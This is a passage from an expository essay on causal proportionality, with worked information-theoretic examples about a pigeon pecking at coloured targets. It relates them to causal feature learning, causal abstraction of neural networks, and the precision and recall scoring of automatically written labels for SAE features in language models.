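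Dividing by H(Y) removes the range of outcomes from the control ratio, so the ratio doesn't quite measure fine control. The switch and the ten-level dimmer both score 1, since each completely determines what its own bulb does. If all settings are equally likely, the undivided information is 1 bit for the switch and about 3.3 bits for the dimmer. Bourrat calls this quantity the range of causal influence. Gebharter and Eronen set it aside because they want to compare causes of the same effect. H(Y) is the same for all such causes, so dividing by it doesn't change their ranking.

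### The pigeon in numbers

Gebharter and Eronen illustrate their measures with a low-level cause that has four equally likely states and an effect that has two values. If the four states are colours, this becomes a version of Sophie's case. Suppose Sophie is shown scarlet, crimson, blue and green targets equally often and pecks only at the scarlet and crimson ones. She then pecks half the time, so the entropy of the effect, H(Y), is 1 bit.

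If the cause variable lists every colour, H(X) is 2 bits. The colour determines whether Sophie pecks, so H(Y|X) is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit. Control is therefore 1/1 = 1. Because H(Y|X) is 0, the joint entropy equals H(X), and proportionality is 1/2. If the variable has only the values "red" and "not red", H(X) falls to 1 bit while the mutual information stays at 1 bit, so control and proportionality are both 1.

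The values "scarlet" and "not scarlet" take a little more work:

1. The target is scarlet a quarter of the time, which gives H(X) = 0.811 bits.
2. Sophie always pecks at scarlet, so no uncertainty remains in that case.
3. A target that isn't scarlet is crimson, blue or green, and she pecks at one of these three. A one-in-three chance has an entropy of 0.918 bits.
4. This case arises three quarters of the time, so H(Y|X) = 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.689 bits.
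5. The information is 1 − 0.689 = 0.311 bits, and control is 0.311 / 1 = 0.311.
6. The joint entropy is 0.811 + 0.689 = 1.5 bits, and proportionality is 0.311 / 1.5 = 0.207.

The last row of the table below gives the opposite error, a variable that lumps blue together with the two reds.

| Values of the cause variable | Control, I/H(Y) | I/H(X) | Proportionality, I/H(X,Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| each colour separately | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
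| red, not red | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| scarlet, not scarlet | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| scarlet or crimson or blue, green | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

"Scarlet" is too narrow and "scarlet or crimson or blue" is too broad, but they get the same score. Breaking the score down doesn't distinguish them either, because both have the same two conditional entropies, 0.689 and 0.5 bits. Only the separate pecking rates show whether a description is too narrow or too broad. Sophie pecks at every scarlet target and a third of the others, while for the broader description she pecks at two thirds of the targets it covers and none of the green ones. Tests of feature labels distinguish these two errors by reporting precision and recall.

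The ratios are calculated from entropies, so they also do not depend on which value of the cause produces which effect. The claim that blue or green targets make Sophie peck is backwards, since she pecks at red targets and not at the others. But it divides the colours in the same way as "red, not red", so its variable scores a perfect 1 on every ratio. The ratios measure how well a variable divides up the cause, not whether a claim assigns the right effect to each part.

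Bourrat's example of two strains of bacteria shows what the drop in proportionality from 1 to 0.5 for the full list of colours means in practice. In one strain, a gene has four variants, two of which make the bacteria resist an antibiotic. In the other, the gene has two variants, one of which gives resistance. Both genes carry 1 bit of information about resistance, but replacing the current variant with a different one chosen at random changes the outcome two thirds of the time in the first strain and every time in the second. The same would be true of repainting Sophie's target at random.

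The penalty depends on how finely one chooses to divide the cause. With 16 equally likely shades, half of them red, proportionality falls to 0.25. With a million equally likely texts, half of which make a feature fire, the full list of texts would score about 0.05 on proportionality but still 1 on control. The control score therefore gives no reason to prefer a short label to a complete list of inputs. The proportionality score is much lower for the list, but the size of the drop mostly reflects the list's length.

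One response is to merge the values of a cause as far as possible without losing information about the effect, which would reduce the list of colours to "red, not red". Bourrat attributes this rule to Pocheville and colleagues and objects that it works only for one case at a time. Merging the four gene variants into two would make the two strains look alike, although changing the variant is a different physical operation in each strain. He argues that to compare cases, researchers should fix one kind of intervention for the whole class of phenomena they are studying. A similar worry would apply to scores for different features if the texts were divided up differently for each feature.

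### The trouble with "not scarlet"

Step 3 of the calculation assumed that a target that isn't scarlet is equally likely to be crimson, blue or green. The phrase "not scarlet" doesn't imply this. Making the target "not scarlet" is an ambiguous intervention, because whether Sophie pecks depends on which other colour the experimenter chooses.

In such cases, Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Building compressed causal models of the world* (2024), calculate the probability of the effect under a coarse intervention as the average of its probabilities under the finer interventions, weighted by how often each occurs. For "not scarlet" with equal weights, this is (1 + 0 + 0)/3, or one third.

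Different weights give different scores. Suppose 45 per cent of targets are scarlet, 5 per cent crimson, 25 per cent blue and 25 per cent green. Sophie still pecks half the time, but "scarlet, not scarlet" now scores 0.76 for control and 0.61 for proportionality. If there are no crimson targets, it scores 1 on both. McDonald's factory is a similar case, because it makes only scarlet and cyan paint. Franklin-Hall's variable, which has only those two values, would also score 1 on both ratios, because the probabilities used to calculate them leave out every other colour.

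By contrast, "red, not red" scores 1 whatever the mixture of shades, as long as Sophie sees both red and non-red targets, because she pecks at every shade of red and at no other colour. This suggests a practical test for a coarse description. If changing only the mixture of cases within a category changes the rate of the effect, the category combines cases that differ in their effects. For a feature, the mixture would depend on which texts the researcher used.

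### Coarser causes never carry more information

Yablo and others hoped proportionality would show that an intention, and not only the neural activity underlying it, can be a cause in its own right. Gebharter and Eronen use their measures to argue that proportionality can't show this. They assume that the low-level state determines the high-level one, as a target's shade determines whether it is red, and that several low-level states can correspond to the same high-level state.

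They accept that a high-level cause can be more proportional than the low-level states behind it, as "red" is more proportional than the list of colours. But which cause is more proportional depends on the effect. In their first numerical example, the high-level cause scores 1 and the low-level cause 0.5 when the effect is also high-level. When the effect is low-level and has four values, the scores are reversed. Philosophical argument alone can't determine which kind of case is more common.

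Christian List and Peter Menzies argued that high-level causes are usually preferable to low-level ones, because the details of how a mental state is realised in the brain rarely matter to its effects. Gebharter and Eronen agree that when those details make no difference, the high-level cause is at least as proportional as the low-level one, but they doubt that this condition is often met. It fails even if a mental state leads to another with probability 0.70 when one neural state realises it and 0.69 when a different one does. They also show that the high-level cause can sometimes remain slightly more proportional when the condition fails, so the failure alone doesn't establish which cause is more proportional.

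Their main argument is about control. Let A be the coarse version of a cause X, so that X fixes the value of A. The information that X carries about Y then splits into two parts:

I(Y;X) = I(Y;A) + I(Y;X|A).

The last term is the information that the details of X add once A is known. It can be zero but never negative, so A can match X but not exceed it. When A is "scarlet, not scarlet", the split is 1 = 0.311 + 0.689, so the coarse variable loses 0.689 bits. When A is "red, not red", the split is 1 = 1 + 0, so it loses nothing.

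This result assumes that the colours have the same probabilities under both descriptions. Suppose a trainer shows red targets 90 per cent of the time. The full list of colours then carries only 0.47 bits about pecking, because pecking is already fairly predictable. If the trainer tosses a coin to choose between red and not red, the coarse variable carries 1 bit. The increase comes from the changed probabilities, and the full list would also carry 1 bit if red targets appeared half the time.

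Gebharter and Eronen conclude that a high-level cause has no causal power beyond that of its low-level basis, however proportional it is. They add that proportionality is the wrong measure of causal power because it is symmetric, giving equal weight to how well the cause can be inferred from the effect and how well the effect can be inferred from the cause. In another of their examples, the high-level cause is more proportional than the low-level one (0.085 against 0.069) but gives less control (0.158 against 0.195).

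Gebharter and Eronen extend the conclusion to explanation, because they hold that a better explanation answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different. On this view, a high-level explanation can be as good as a low-level one when the extra details add nothing, but it can never be better. Woodward claims only this much for his revised standard, (P*). Since (P*) has no clause (b), they argue that it is in effect the control ratio relabeled as proportionality.

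Gebharter and Eronen allow that high-level explanations may have practical advantages, in being easier to grasp, compute with or generalise. Those are the usual reasons for giving a feature a three-word label, so their argument is no objection to such labels. But it does mean that a label's advantage over the full record of inputs cannot come from the information it carries about the feature.

### Whether people judge causal claims this way

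In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, a commentary on Woodward, Kinney and Lombrozo wrote that they knew of no experiments directly testing whether people give up information for simplicity when they make general causal claims. They later ran six, with nearly 2,400 participants. They measure information loss as I(Y;X) − I(Y;A), the quantity that was 0.689 bits in the example above. Following Woodward's later view, they count "red, not red" and a finer division as equally proportional, and treat the preference for the shorter description separately.

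In the first experiment, 450 adults read about an invented mushroom, insect or rock. The insect, the Bricofly, sometimes develops blue wings. Participants learned that blue wings developed in 70 per cent of larvae raised in a warm, dry tank and in 1 per cent of those raised in a cold tank, whether humid or dry. For a warm, humid tank, the figure was 70, 85 or 98 per cent, depending on the participant's group. Participants then rated, from −3 to 3, how good it would be to include certain statements in a summary. The short statement was that raising larvae in a warm tank causes blue wings, and the detailed one specified a warm, humid tank.

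When humidity made no difference, participants rated the short statement higher on average. At 85 per cent the ratings did not differ significantly, and at 98 per cent participants preferred the detailed statement. The second experiment, with 483 people, lowered the figure for warm, dry tanks to 55 per cent and had participants rate the short statement before they saw the others. They again preferred the short statement when humidity made no difference and the detailed one at 98 per cent, but they now also preferred the detailed one at 85 per cent, where the short statement lost more information than in the first experiment.

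| Experiment | Blue wings in warm, humid tanks | Blue wings in warm, dry tanks | Information lost by the short claim (bits) | Participants who rated the short claim above the detailed one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 0 | 36% |
| 1 | 85% | 70% | 0.01 | 21% |
| 1 | 98% | 70% | 0.06 | 10% |
| 2 | 55% | 55% | 0 | 39% |
| 2 | 85% | 55% | 0.04 | 10% |
| 2 | 98% | 55% | 0.11 | 2% |

The trend is clear, but the regression explained only about 8 per cent of the variance in the difference between the two ratings in the first experiment and 21 per cent in the second. Even when the extra detail was useless, most people did not rate the short claim strictly higher. An earlier report of the same two experiments, *Evaluations of Causal Claims Reflect a Trade-Off Between Informativeness and Compression*, gives much larger losses, such as 0.31 bits instead of 0.06, because it uses a different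 formula. Both formulas put the conditions in the same order, and the argument relies mainly on that order.

These ratings don't follow Gebharter and Eronen's proportionality ratio, although neither paper makes the comparison. In the condition with 98 per cent, "warm, cold" scores 0.46 and the full division into four kinds of tank scores 0.30. The short description also scores higher in the other two conditions of the first experiment. Participants switched to the detailed claim as the loss grew, which fits a trade-off between information and brevity better than a single score that combines the two. The comparison can only be rough, because people rated individual statements, while the ratio applies to whole variables.

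In both experiments, some participants saw a version in which the second factor was a background condition, such as spraying the larvae with water, instead of a property of the tank. This did not significantly change how information loss affected the ratings. Kinney and Lombrozo take this as support for treating proportionality and stability as two forms of preserving information when someone simplifies a causal model. The support is limited because, as they acknowledge, warmth and humidity might count as two variables even in the version meant to refine one. Their third experiment, with 458 people, therefore used bands of a single temperature scale. It also tested a rival explanation, that people prefer the cause whose presence, compared with its absence, most raises the probability of the effect. Ratings changed when information loss changed, but not when only this difference in probability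 did.

The remaining experiments asked participants to use the information to make a decision. In the fourth, 372 people decided either which headache medicines a pharmacy should stock or which training programmes a company should require for new employees. In the medicine version, Type-1 Reptol, an invented drug, helped 85 or 98 per cent of patients, and Type-2 Reptol helped 70 per cent. The type didn't matter if a medicine had to help at least 50 per cent of patients to be stocked, but it did if the threshold was 80 per cent. Across both versions, participants rated the general claim about as highly as the detailed one when the detail didn't affect the decision. When it did, they preferred the detailed claim, and more strongly when the detail carried more information. Kinney and Lombrozo excluded 408 people for failing comprehension checks, more than they kept, but report similar patterns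 with everyone included.

In the fifth experiment, 400 people summarised what they had learned in their own words. They too mentioned the finer distinctions more often if these affected the decision, but the amount of information lost had no significant effect on how often they did so. In the sixth, 202 people bought a note card to use later in a game. One card said only that mushrooms were stronger remedies than flowers, and the other ranked all five remedies. Most people took the detailed card when both cost the same. When it cost 20 gold coins more, many switched to the short one, especially if the mushrooms were all about equally strong. Another version of this experiment replicated the effect of price but not the effect of information loss.

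On this evidence, how much detail people want in a causal claim depends partly on how they plan to use it. Woodward resists making proportionality depend on individual interests in this way. The findings also concern only general claims. Kinney and Lombrozo cite a 2017 study by Bechlivanidis and colleagues in which people explaining a single event preferred concrete detail even when it didn't help predict the effect.

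## Formal theories of exact simplification

A backwards claim about Sophie can score perfectly on the information ratios, because the ratios don't depend on whether the claim matches what she does when someone changes the target. Two theories from computer science include that comparison. Causal feature learning constructs the coarsest variable that keeps all the effects of more detailed variables, such as the pixels of an image, on some outcome. In causal abstraction, a simple model already proposed is tested by whether it correctly predicts the results of interventions on a detailed one.

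### Grouping inputs by their effects

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, ask which property of an image causes a behaviour, such as a driver's braking or a neuron's firing. They don't want to rely on a hand-made list of candidate properties, and single pixels are too fine-grained. Their method instead sorts all possible images into groups and treats the groups as the values of the cause.

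One can sort the images by observation or by intervention. The observational grouping puts images i and j together if the behaviour T is equally likely when either of them turns up:

P(T | I = i) = P(T | I = j).

The causal grouping puts them together if T is equally likely when someone produces either of them:

P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j)).

Here "man" means a manipulation that changes the pixels and leaves everything else alone, including whatever normally produces such images. Chalupka and colleagues define the visual cause of T as the variable whose values are the causal groups.

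In their running example, two hidden coins determine the image. If the first coin lands heads, the image contains a vertical bar, and if the second lands heads, it contains a horizontal bar. The behaviour responds to the horizontal bar and, separately, to the first coin. It doesn't respond to the vertical bar, but this bar appears exactly when the first coin lands heads, so it is still a good predictor. With some invented probabilities, the example looks like this:

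| Image | Probability of T when the image turns up | Probability of T when someone produces the image |
|---|---|---|
| no bars | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| vertical bar only | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| horizontal bar only | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| both bars | 0.9 | 0.75 |

The last column averages over the first coin, because drawing a vertical bar on an image does not affect the coin. An image without a horizontal bar therefore gives (0.1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.25, whether or not it has a vertical one.

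In this example, observation yields four groups and intervention yields two, because the vertical bar splits each causal group in half. A description of the cause that used all four observational groups would include a distinction that makes no difference to the effect.

In this example, every causal group is made up of whole observational groups. Chalupka and colleagues prove in their Causal Coarsening Theorem that this is almost always the case. Many settings of the underlying probabilities can produce the same observational grouping. The settings in which some observational group straddles two causal groups have measure zero, meaning that they take up no volume in the space of possible settings, just as a line takes up no area on a page. The proof shows that straddling requires a certain polynomial equation to hold exactly among the probabilities, which happens only on a set of measure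 zero. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) extends the theorem to cases where the effects need grouping too, again with exceptions of measure zero.

An exception arises if the 0.4 and 0.6 in the table both become 0.5. The image with only a vertical bar and the image with only a horizontal bar then fall into one observational group, although producing them gives probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. Chalupka and colleagues describe their two bars as equally strongly correlated with the behaviour. If that is exactly true and the coins are fair and independent, the two middle rows must be equal, and their own example would be an exception.

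The theorem also gives no special weight to symmetric settings, which a designed or trained system might well have. Near misses can cause trouble in practice too. With 0.49 and 0.51 in the middle rows, the theorem holds, but telling the two images apart would take thousands of observations.

When the theorem holds, it saves a lot of work, because one experiment per observational group is enough to label every image in the group. Chalupka and colleagues labelled simulated images of bars this way, trained a small neural network on the labels, and used the network to alter images as little as possible so as to switch the behaviour on or off. Almost 40 per cent of the alterations failed, so correct labels for the observed images were not enough to classify the unusual images that the network produced. They added the results to the training data and repeated the process, and after twenty rounds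 only about 6 per cent failed.

Chalupka and colleagues do not discuss language models, but these avoid the confounding in this example when the cause is the complete input text. That text determines whether a feature fires, so a hidden coin can affect the feature only through the text. The observational and causal groupings of complete texts are therefore the same. Confounding returns when a label describes only part of the text, such as one word that tends to appear alongside others. It also returns when the supposed cause is one component's activity and the effect is the model's output, because the text influences both that component and the rest of the network.

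Even when the two groupings coincide, the probabilities may differ. Chalupka and colleagues give the example of an image that can only be all black or all white, with a hidden factor that influences both the image and the behaviour. Both methods find the same two groups, but the behaviour may be much more common when a white image occurs on its own than when someone makes the image white. A description can therefore group the cases correctly and still misrepresent the strength of the effect.

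### The link to proportionality

Chalupka and colleagues did not connect their work to the debate over Sophie. Fang and Zhang (2024) argue in *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* that the idea behind causal feature learning is essentially Yablo's.

Their argument relies on the idea of a determinate effect. "Make the target red" is an ambiguous instruction, because an experimenter could use scarlet or crimson. If pecking is equally probable whichever shade the experimenter picks, the instruction still has a determinate effect on pecking. This corresponds to Yablo's condition that red is enough for pecking. His other condition, that red is required, corresponds to choosing the coarsest description that still has determinate effects. Grouping images by P(T | man(I)) satisfies both conditions, because all the images in a group have the same effect, and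 merging any two groups would put images with different effects together.

On this account, the main problem with "scarlet, not scarlet" is that "not scarlet" has no determinate effect. Kinney and Lombrozo average over the colours it covers, while Fang and Zhang rule it out.

They also give a reason to prefer the coarsest description. A coarser causal claim is more informative because it implies the finer ones without being implied by them. They prove that if a variable is a cause with determinate effects, then so is every finer version of it. If red rather than not-red makes a difference to pecking, then so does scarlet rather than cyan, and so does crimson rather than amber, but the claim about scarlet and cyan implies nothing about crimson.

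This is compatible with Gebharter and Eronen's result that a coarse cause never carries more information about an effect than the fine one beneath it, because they assume that someone knows the probability of the effect for every value of the cause. Fang and Zhang compare bare statements that one variable is a cause of another, and the statement that exact shade is a cause of pecking leaves open which shades matter. If it also gave the outcome for each shade, the coarse claim would lose its advantage. Fang and Zhang accept that their result covers only certain kinds of statement, and that a detailed explanation can contain useful information about mechanisms.

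Fang and Zhang are more tolerant than Woodward or Blanchard of lumped causes such as "red target or tickling". Blanchard objected that tickling, unlike another colour, can occur together with a red target. Fang and Zhang answer that one can redescribe the added case as tickling without a red target, which removes the overlap. They accept the lumped cause as more proportional if tickling is among the possibilities under study, and "red" as more proportional if only the colour can change. By this standard, a label that joins several unrelated triggers of a neuron with "or" could be perfectly proportional.

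So far the effect has been fixed and the question has been how to describe the cause, which suits explaining what makes a feature fire. In *Proportionality and the Effect-of-Cause Question*, Eberhardt, Fang and Zhang (2024) instead fix the cause and ask how finely to describe the effect. Eberhardt is also one of the developers of causal feature learning. Mirroring the account for causes, they recommend the finest description of the effect on which the cause has determinate effects.

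For a given effect, there is exactly one coarsest cause with determinate effects, but a given cause may have no single finest effect. In one of the paper's examples, an intervention leads to four outcomes with probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, or 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, depending on how someone carries it out. Merging outcome 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 either way, and so does merging 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. The cause has determinate effects under both groupings, and neither grouping is finer than the other. The paper doesn't apply this to language models, but descriptions of how a feature's firing affects the next word could have the same problem, with two equally good ways of grouping the words.

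### When a simple model is exact

A feature label usually relates one cause to one effect, whereas a claim about a circuit involves several steps and may be right about the final output but wrong about the steps. Causal abstraction compares whole models, including their intermediate variables.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use causal abstraction to ask what it takes for a system, such as a brain or a neural network, to carry out a particular algorithm. They treat both the system and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from those of other variables. Running the model means applying the rules in order, starting from the inputs. The simplest kind of intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value.

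Let L be the detailed model and H the simple one. Comparing them requires two translations:

- The state map, τ, turns a complete state of L into a state of H.
- The intervention map, ω, turns an intervention on L into an intervention on H.

H is an exact simplification of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

where L_i is the detailed model after the intervention. The left side runs the detailed model and then translates the result. The right side translates the intervention and then runs the simple model. Mathematicians say that running and translating commute if both orders lead to the same place.

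Sophie can serve as a small example, though Geiger, Harding and Icard don't use her here. The detailed model has a rule for every shade, and the simple model has one rule for "red" and one for "not red". If someone paints the target crimson, running the detailed model gives "crimson, peck", which translates to "red, peck". Translating the intervention first gives "make the target red", and running the simple model then also gives "red, peck". If the simple model uses "scarlet" and "not scarlet" instead, the two orders give different results. Crimson translates to "not scarlet", for which the simple model predicts no peck, but the detailed model still predicts a peck.

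Most applications use a stricter version, constructive abstraction, in which each variable in the simple model has its own cluster of detailed variables and a rule for reading its value from them. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) show that any such translation can be broken down into dropping some variables, grouping others, and merging some of the remaining values. Unusually for interpretability research, they connect merging values with proportionality, citing Yablo and Woodward and retelling the pigeon example. They add that the right level of detail depends on the purpose of the explanation.

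### A network that compares pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the definition with a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, in the sense that both match or both don't. Chimpanzees can learn to do this, but pigeons have not managed it. An obvious algorithm takes four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each either 0 or 1, and has three steps:

1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise.
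2. B₂ is 1 if A₃ = A₄, and 0 otherwise.
3. C is 1 if B₁ = B₂, and 0 otherwise.

The detailed model is a small neural network that they built by hand. It uses the function ReLU(n) = max(0, n), which replaces negative numbers with zero. From the inputs x₁ to x₄, the first hidden layer computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

At most one of h₁ and h₂ is above zero, so their sum is the size of the difference within the first pair. Call this d₁, and call the corresponding sum for the second pair d₂. The second hidden layer computes

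k₁ = ReLU(d₁ − d₂), k₂ = ReLU(d₂ − d₁), k₃ = d₁, k₄ = d₂,

and the output is

y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄) = ReLU(|d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂)).

The translation reads each A from the corresponding x. It sets B₁ to 1 if h₁ = h₂, B₂ to 1 if h₃ = h₄, and C to 1 if y is zero. It ignores the second hidden layer. On inputs of 0 and 1, the network and the algorithm then agree:

| First pair | Second pair | d₁ | d₂ | y | C read from the network | C in the algorithm |
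|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches | matches | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| matches | differs | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| differs | matches | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| differs | differs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the minus signs before 0.99 make the sum −1.98, which the final ReLU turns into 0. With plus signs, the sum would be 1.98, and the network would wrongly treat two mismatched pairs as unalike. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues subtract the same two terms in a larger version of the network.

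The table covers only the outputs. A researcher can check the intermediate steps with interchange interventions. Suppose the network runs on 1, 1, 0, 1, so that the first pair matches, the second differs, and y is 0.01. The researcher replaces h₁ and h₂ with 1 and 0, their values on the input 1, 0, 0, 0. Now d₁ and d₂ are both 1, and y falls to 0. In the algorithm, the corresponding intervention sets B₁ to 0. B₂ is already 0, so C changes from 0 to 1, the value that corresponds to y = 0.

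Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues checked their larger network by computer. Each input is four shapes, each a triangle, square or pentagon, so there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs. An interchange intervention can combine one of these with a second input in 6,561 ways, or with a second and a third in 531,441 ways. The network and the algorithm agreed on all of them. For networks that match an algorithm less well, Geiger and colleagues use interchange intervention accuracy, the share of these interventions on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Similar interventions can test labels for single neurons.

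The abstraction is exact only if the rule for reading B₁ gives no value when h₁ and h₂ are both 1. Inputs of 0 and 1 only ever produce (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1) for these two units. If an experimenter sets both to 1 while the second pair of inputs matches, the rule would set B₁ to 1 because the units are equal, and the algorithm would predict y = 0. But the next layer adds the units, as if the first pair of inputs differed by 2, and the network outputs y = 0.02.

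The definition permits this, because the translations may leave some states out. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that constructive abstraction covers only interventions that stay within what the model does on its possible inputs. Interchange interventions meet this condition because they copy values that a component takes on some input. Turning a feature up to many times its normal strength may well leave this range, and an algorithm that describes the network perfectly in normal use need not predict the result.

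### Outside the tested range

The inputs themselves can also go out of range. Geiger, Harding and Icard do not try their network on numbers other than 0 and 1, but the arithmetic is simple. For the inputs 200, 0, 1, 0:

1. The differences are d₁ = 200 and d₂ = 1, so |d₁ − d₂| = 199.
2. The network subtracts 0.99 × (200 + 1) = 198.99.
3. The output is y = 199 − 198.99 = 0.01.

Neither pair matches, so the algorithm, extended to compare any two numbers, gives C = 1 and predicts y = 0. The network actually outputs 0.01, which means the pairs are unalike.

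The formula also shows that, when both pairs differ, the description fails if one difference is more than 199 times the other. It holds for all other numbers. Replacing 0.99 with 0.999 would raise the limit to 1,999, but replacing it with 1 would make the output zero for every input. "The output is zero when the pairs are alike" is therefore exact for inputs of 0 and 1 but slightly too broad for numbers in general. This failure would be easy to miss in an accuracy score. If d₁ and d₂ were independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the description would fail in about one in 200 cases, giving a score of about 99.5 per cent.

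Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss the general problem as one of generalisation. A child who can compare pairs of shapes and faces might seem to have learned the three-step algorithm, so we might expect the child to succeed with arrows too. If the child fails with arrows, the internal state that seemed to represent sameness did so, at best, within a limited domain. They raise the same worry about methods that search a network for a variable, since the variable may exist only on the narrow set of inputs that the researcher used in the search.

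The LessWrong post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a case in which the restricted range hides a worse mistake. The detailed model has two inputs, X₁ and X₂. Its output copies X₁ through a middle variable, and X₂ has no effect on the output. If only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) are considered, a simple chain from input to middle variable to output passes the test even when the researcher reads the chain's input from X₂. The chain also correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the middle variable. It would suggest that X₂ causes the output, and only a new input such as (1, 0) would expose the error, because the chain predicts 0 when the real output is 1.

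Commenters on the post discuss whether this is a fault in the theory. One shows that it is always possible to construct a detailed model that fits a given abstraction on the inputs tested so far but departs from it on a new one, so some assumption about the inputs is unavoidable. Another suggests adding the condition X₁ = X₂ to the explanation. The post's author agrees that this would make the predictions correct, but denies that it would make the chain a good explanation of the mechanism, even for the two original inputs.

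The answer seems to depend on which interventions the researcher allows. If the researcher can set X₂ by itself, the chain fails, because changing X₂ from 0 to 1 does not change the output. If the two inputs can only change together, "the value of X₁" and "the value of X₂" are two names for the same function of the input, and no test using only such changes could distinguish them. The network for comparing pairs is less worrying, because its description identifies the right parts and fails only for extreme numbers.

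### Several descriptions can pass

Within the range the translations cover, the commuting requirement detects both defects that Woodward's (P*) penalizes. A simple model with a spurious dependence predicts a change that does not occur, and one that omits a real dependence fails to predict a change that does. But the requirement does not test cases that the translations leave out. "Scarlet, cyan" passes if τ has no value for any other colour, although (P*) ranks it below "red, not red" for omitting the others. The requirement also does not test dropped variables. Setting k₁ by hand can change the output of the network for comparing pairs, but the three-step algorithm has no variable for k₁ and so makes no prediction about this.

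Several different descriptions of that network pass on inputs of 0 and 1:

| Description of the network | Exact on inputs of 0 and 1? |
|---|---|
| all 13 variables | yes |
| whether each pair's first item is larger, smaller or equal, and the output | yes |
| whether each pair matches, and the output | yes |
| only the inputs and the output | yes |
| the output depends only on whether the first pair matches | no |

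Causal abstraction rules out the last description but doesn't rank the others. Fang and Zhang's preference for the coarsest cause would favour "whether each pair matches" over the version that also records which item is larger, because which item is larger makes no difference to the output. It gives no reason to prefer either version to the description with only inputs and outputs, which differs from them in which parts of the network it covers. Choosing between them and that description depends on whether the researcher wants to explain the intermediate steps.

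More descriptions become acceptable if researchers may recode the network's state before simplifying it. Some recoding seems necessary. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that in a network trained on the pairs task, no grouping of individual units matched the algorithm, but they found a match after rotating the activity in a hidden layer. Such a rotation replaces single units with directions, as many accounts of features do.

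Geiger, Harding and Icard also show how recoding can go too far. In another circuit, one variable records whether the first pair matches, a second computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies this answer. No variable records whether the second pair matches, and changing the variable for the first pair has no effect on the output. This circuit still counts as an exact match for the three-step algorithm after a suitable recoding. The recoding derives B₂ by comparing the circuit's two intermediate variables, and it translates an intervention on B₁ into a change to the rule that computes the answer. They acknowledge a strong intuition that the circuit doesn't really run the algorithm. They also discuss a proof by Sutter and colleagues that, with unlimited recoding and under mild conditions, a network that performs a task matches any algorithm for it.

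For a single, precisely defined behaviour, Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept even these matches, since a researcher can use each one to control the network in terms of the algorithm. They want stricter limits on recoding when the aim is to predict what a system will do with new inputs, and suggest that allowing only linear maps, such as rotations, may be one way to set them. In support, they cite Huang, Tao and colleagues, who found in 2025 that variables located with linear maps helped to predict how language models would handle altered versions of a task. In one task, the model decides whether a price falls between two numbers, and an altered version might give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

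## Testing descriptions against when features fire

Causal abstraction needs an explicit algorithm to compare with the network, but most SAE features come with only a short phrase that another language model wrote. Researchers usually test the phrase by checking how well it predicts when the feature fires.

### How automatic labelling works

An SAE can have millions of features, far too many for people to label by hand. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, automate the work in three steps:

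1. They run the model on 10 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word) and record where each feature fires.
2. They show a language model 40 short passages on which one feature fires, with the relevant tokens marked, and ask it to describe the pattern.
3. They give the description to a language model acting as a scorer, which uses it to tell passages on which the feature fires from passages on which it doesn't.

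One of their features fires on phrases such as "return to", "circle back" and "forced to retreat". The label they obtained for it mentions prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. A reader can't tell from this whether the feature should also fire on "walked towards". The third step is meant to catch labels that cover too much.

Bills and colleagues scored their neuron labels by simulation. A model used the label to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual values. Paulo and colleagues introduced scores that take less compute and treat a label as a yes-or-no predictor. In detection, a model uses the label to pick out which whole passages make the feature fire. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model uses the label to judge whether the feature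 fires on those tokens.

A label that names the right words but leaves out their context tends to score better on fuzzing than on detection. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) interprets a better score on detection than on fuzzing as a sign that the label has the general context right but misses the particular tokens. But fuzzing may be a weak check on overly broad labels. When EleutherAI marked tokens at random, its scorer mostly failed to identify the marks as wrong.

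### Precision and recall

Treating a label as a predictor makes its size measurable. Huang and colleagues use two standard quantities:

- Precision is the share of the texts that the label covers on which the feature fires.
- Recall is the share of the texts on which the feature fires that the label covers.

Low precision means the label is too broad, and low recall means it is too narrow. The "stop" unit fires on "don't stop" and "won't stop" but not on "bus stop". On these three texts, the label "the word stop" has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, because it covers all three. The label "stop after don't" covers only "don't stop", so it has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2.

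The same calculation works for Sophie if she sees scarlet, crimson, blue and green targets equally often and pecks at the first two colours.

| Description of what she pecks at | Precision | Recall | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| scarlet | 1 | 0.5 | too narrow |
| red | 1 | 1 | right |
| red or blue | 2/3 | 1 | too broad |
| any colour | 0.5 | 1 | too broad |
| blue or green | 0 | 0 | wrong altogether |

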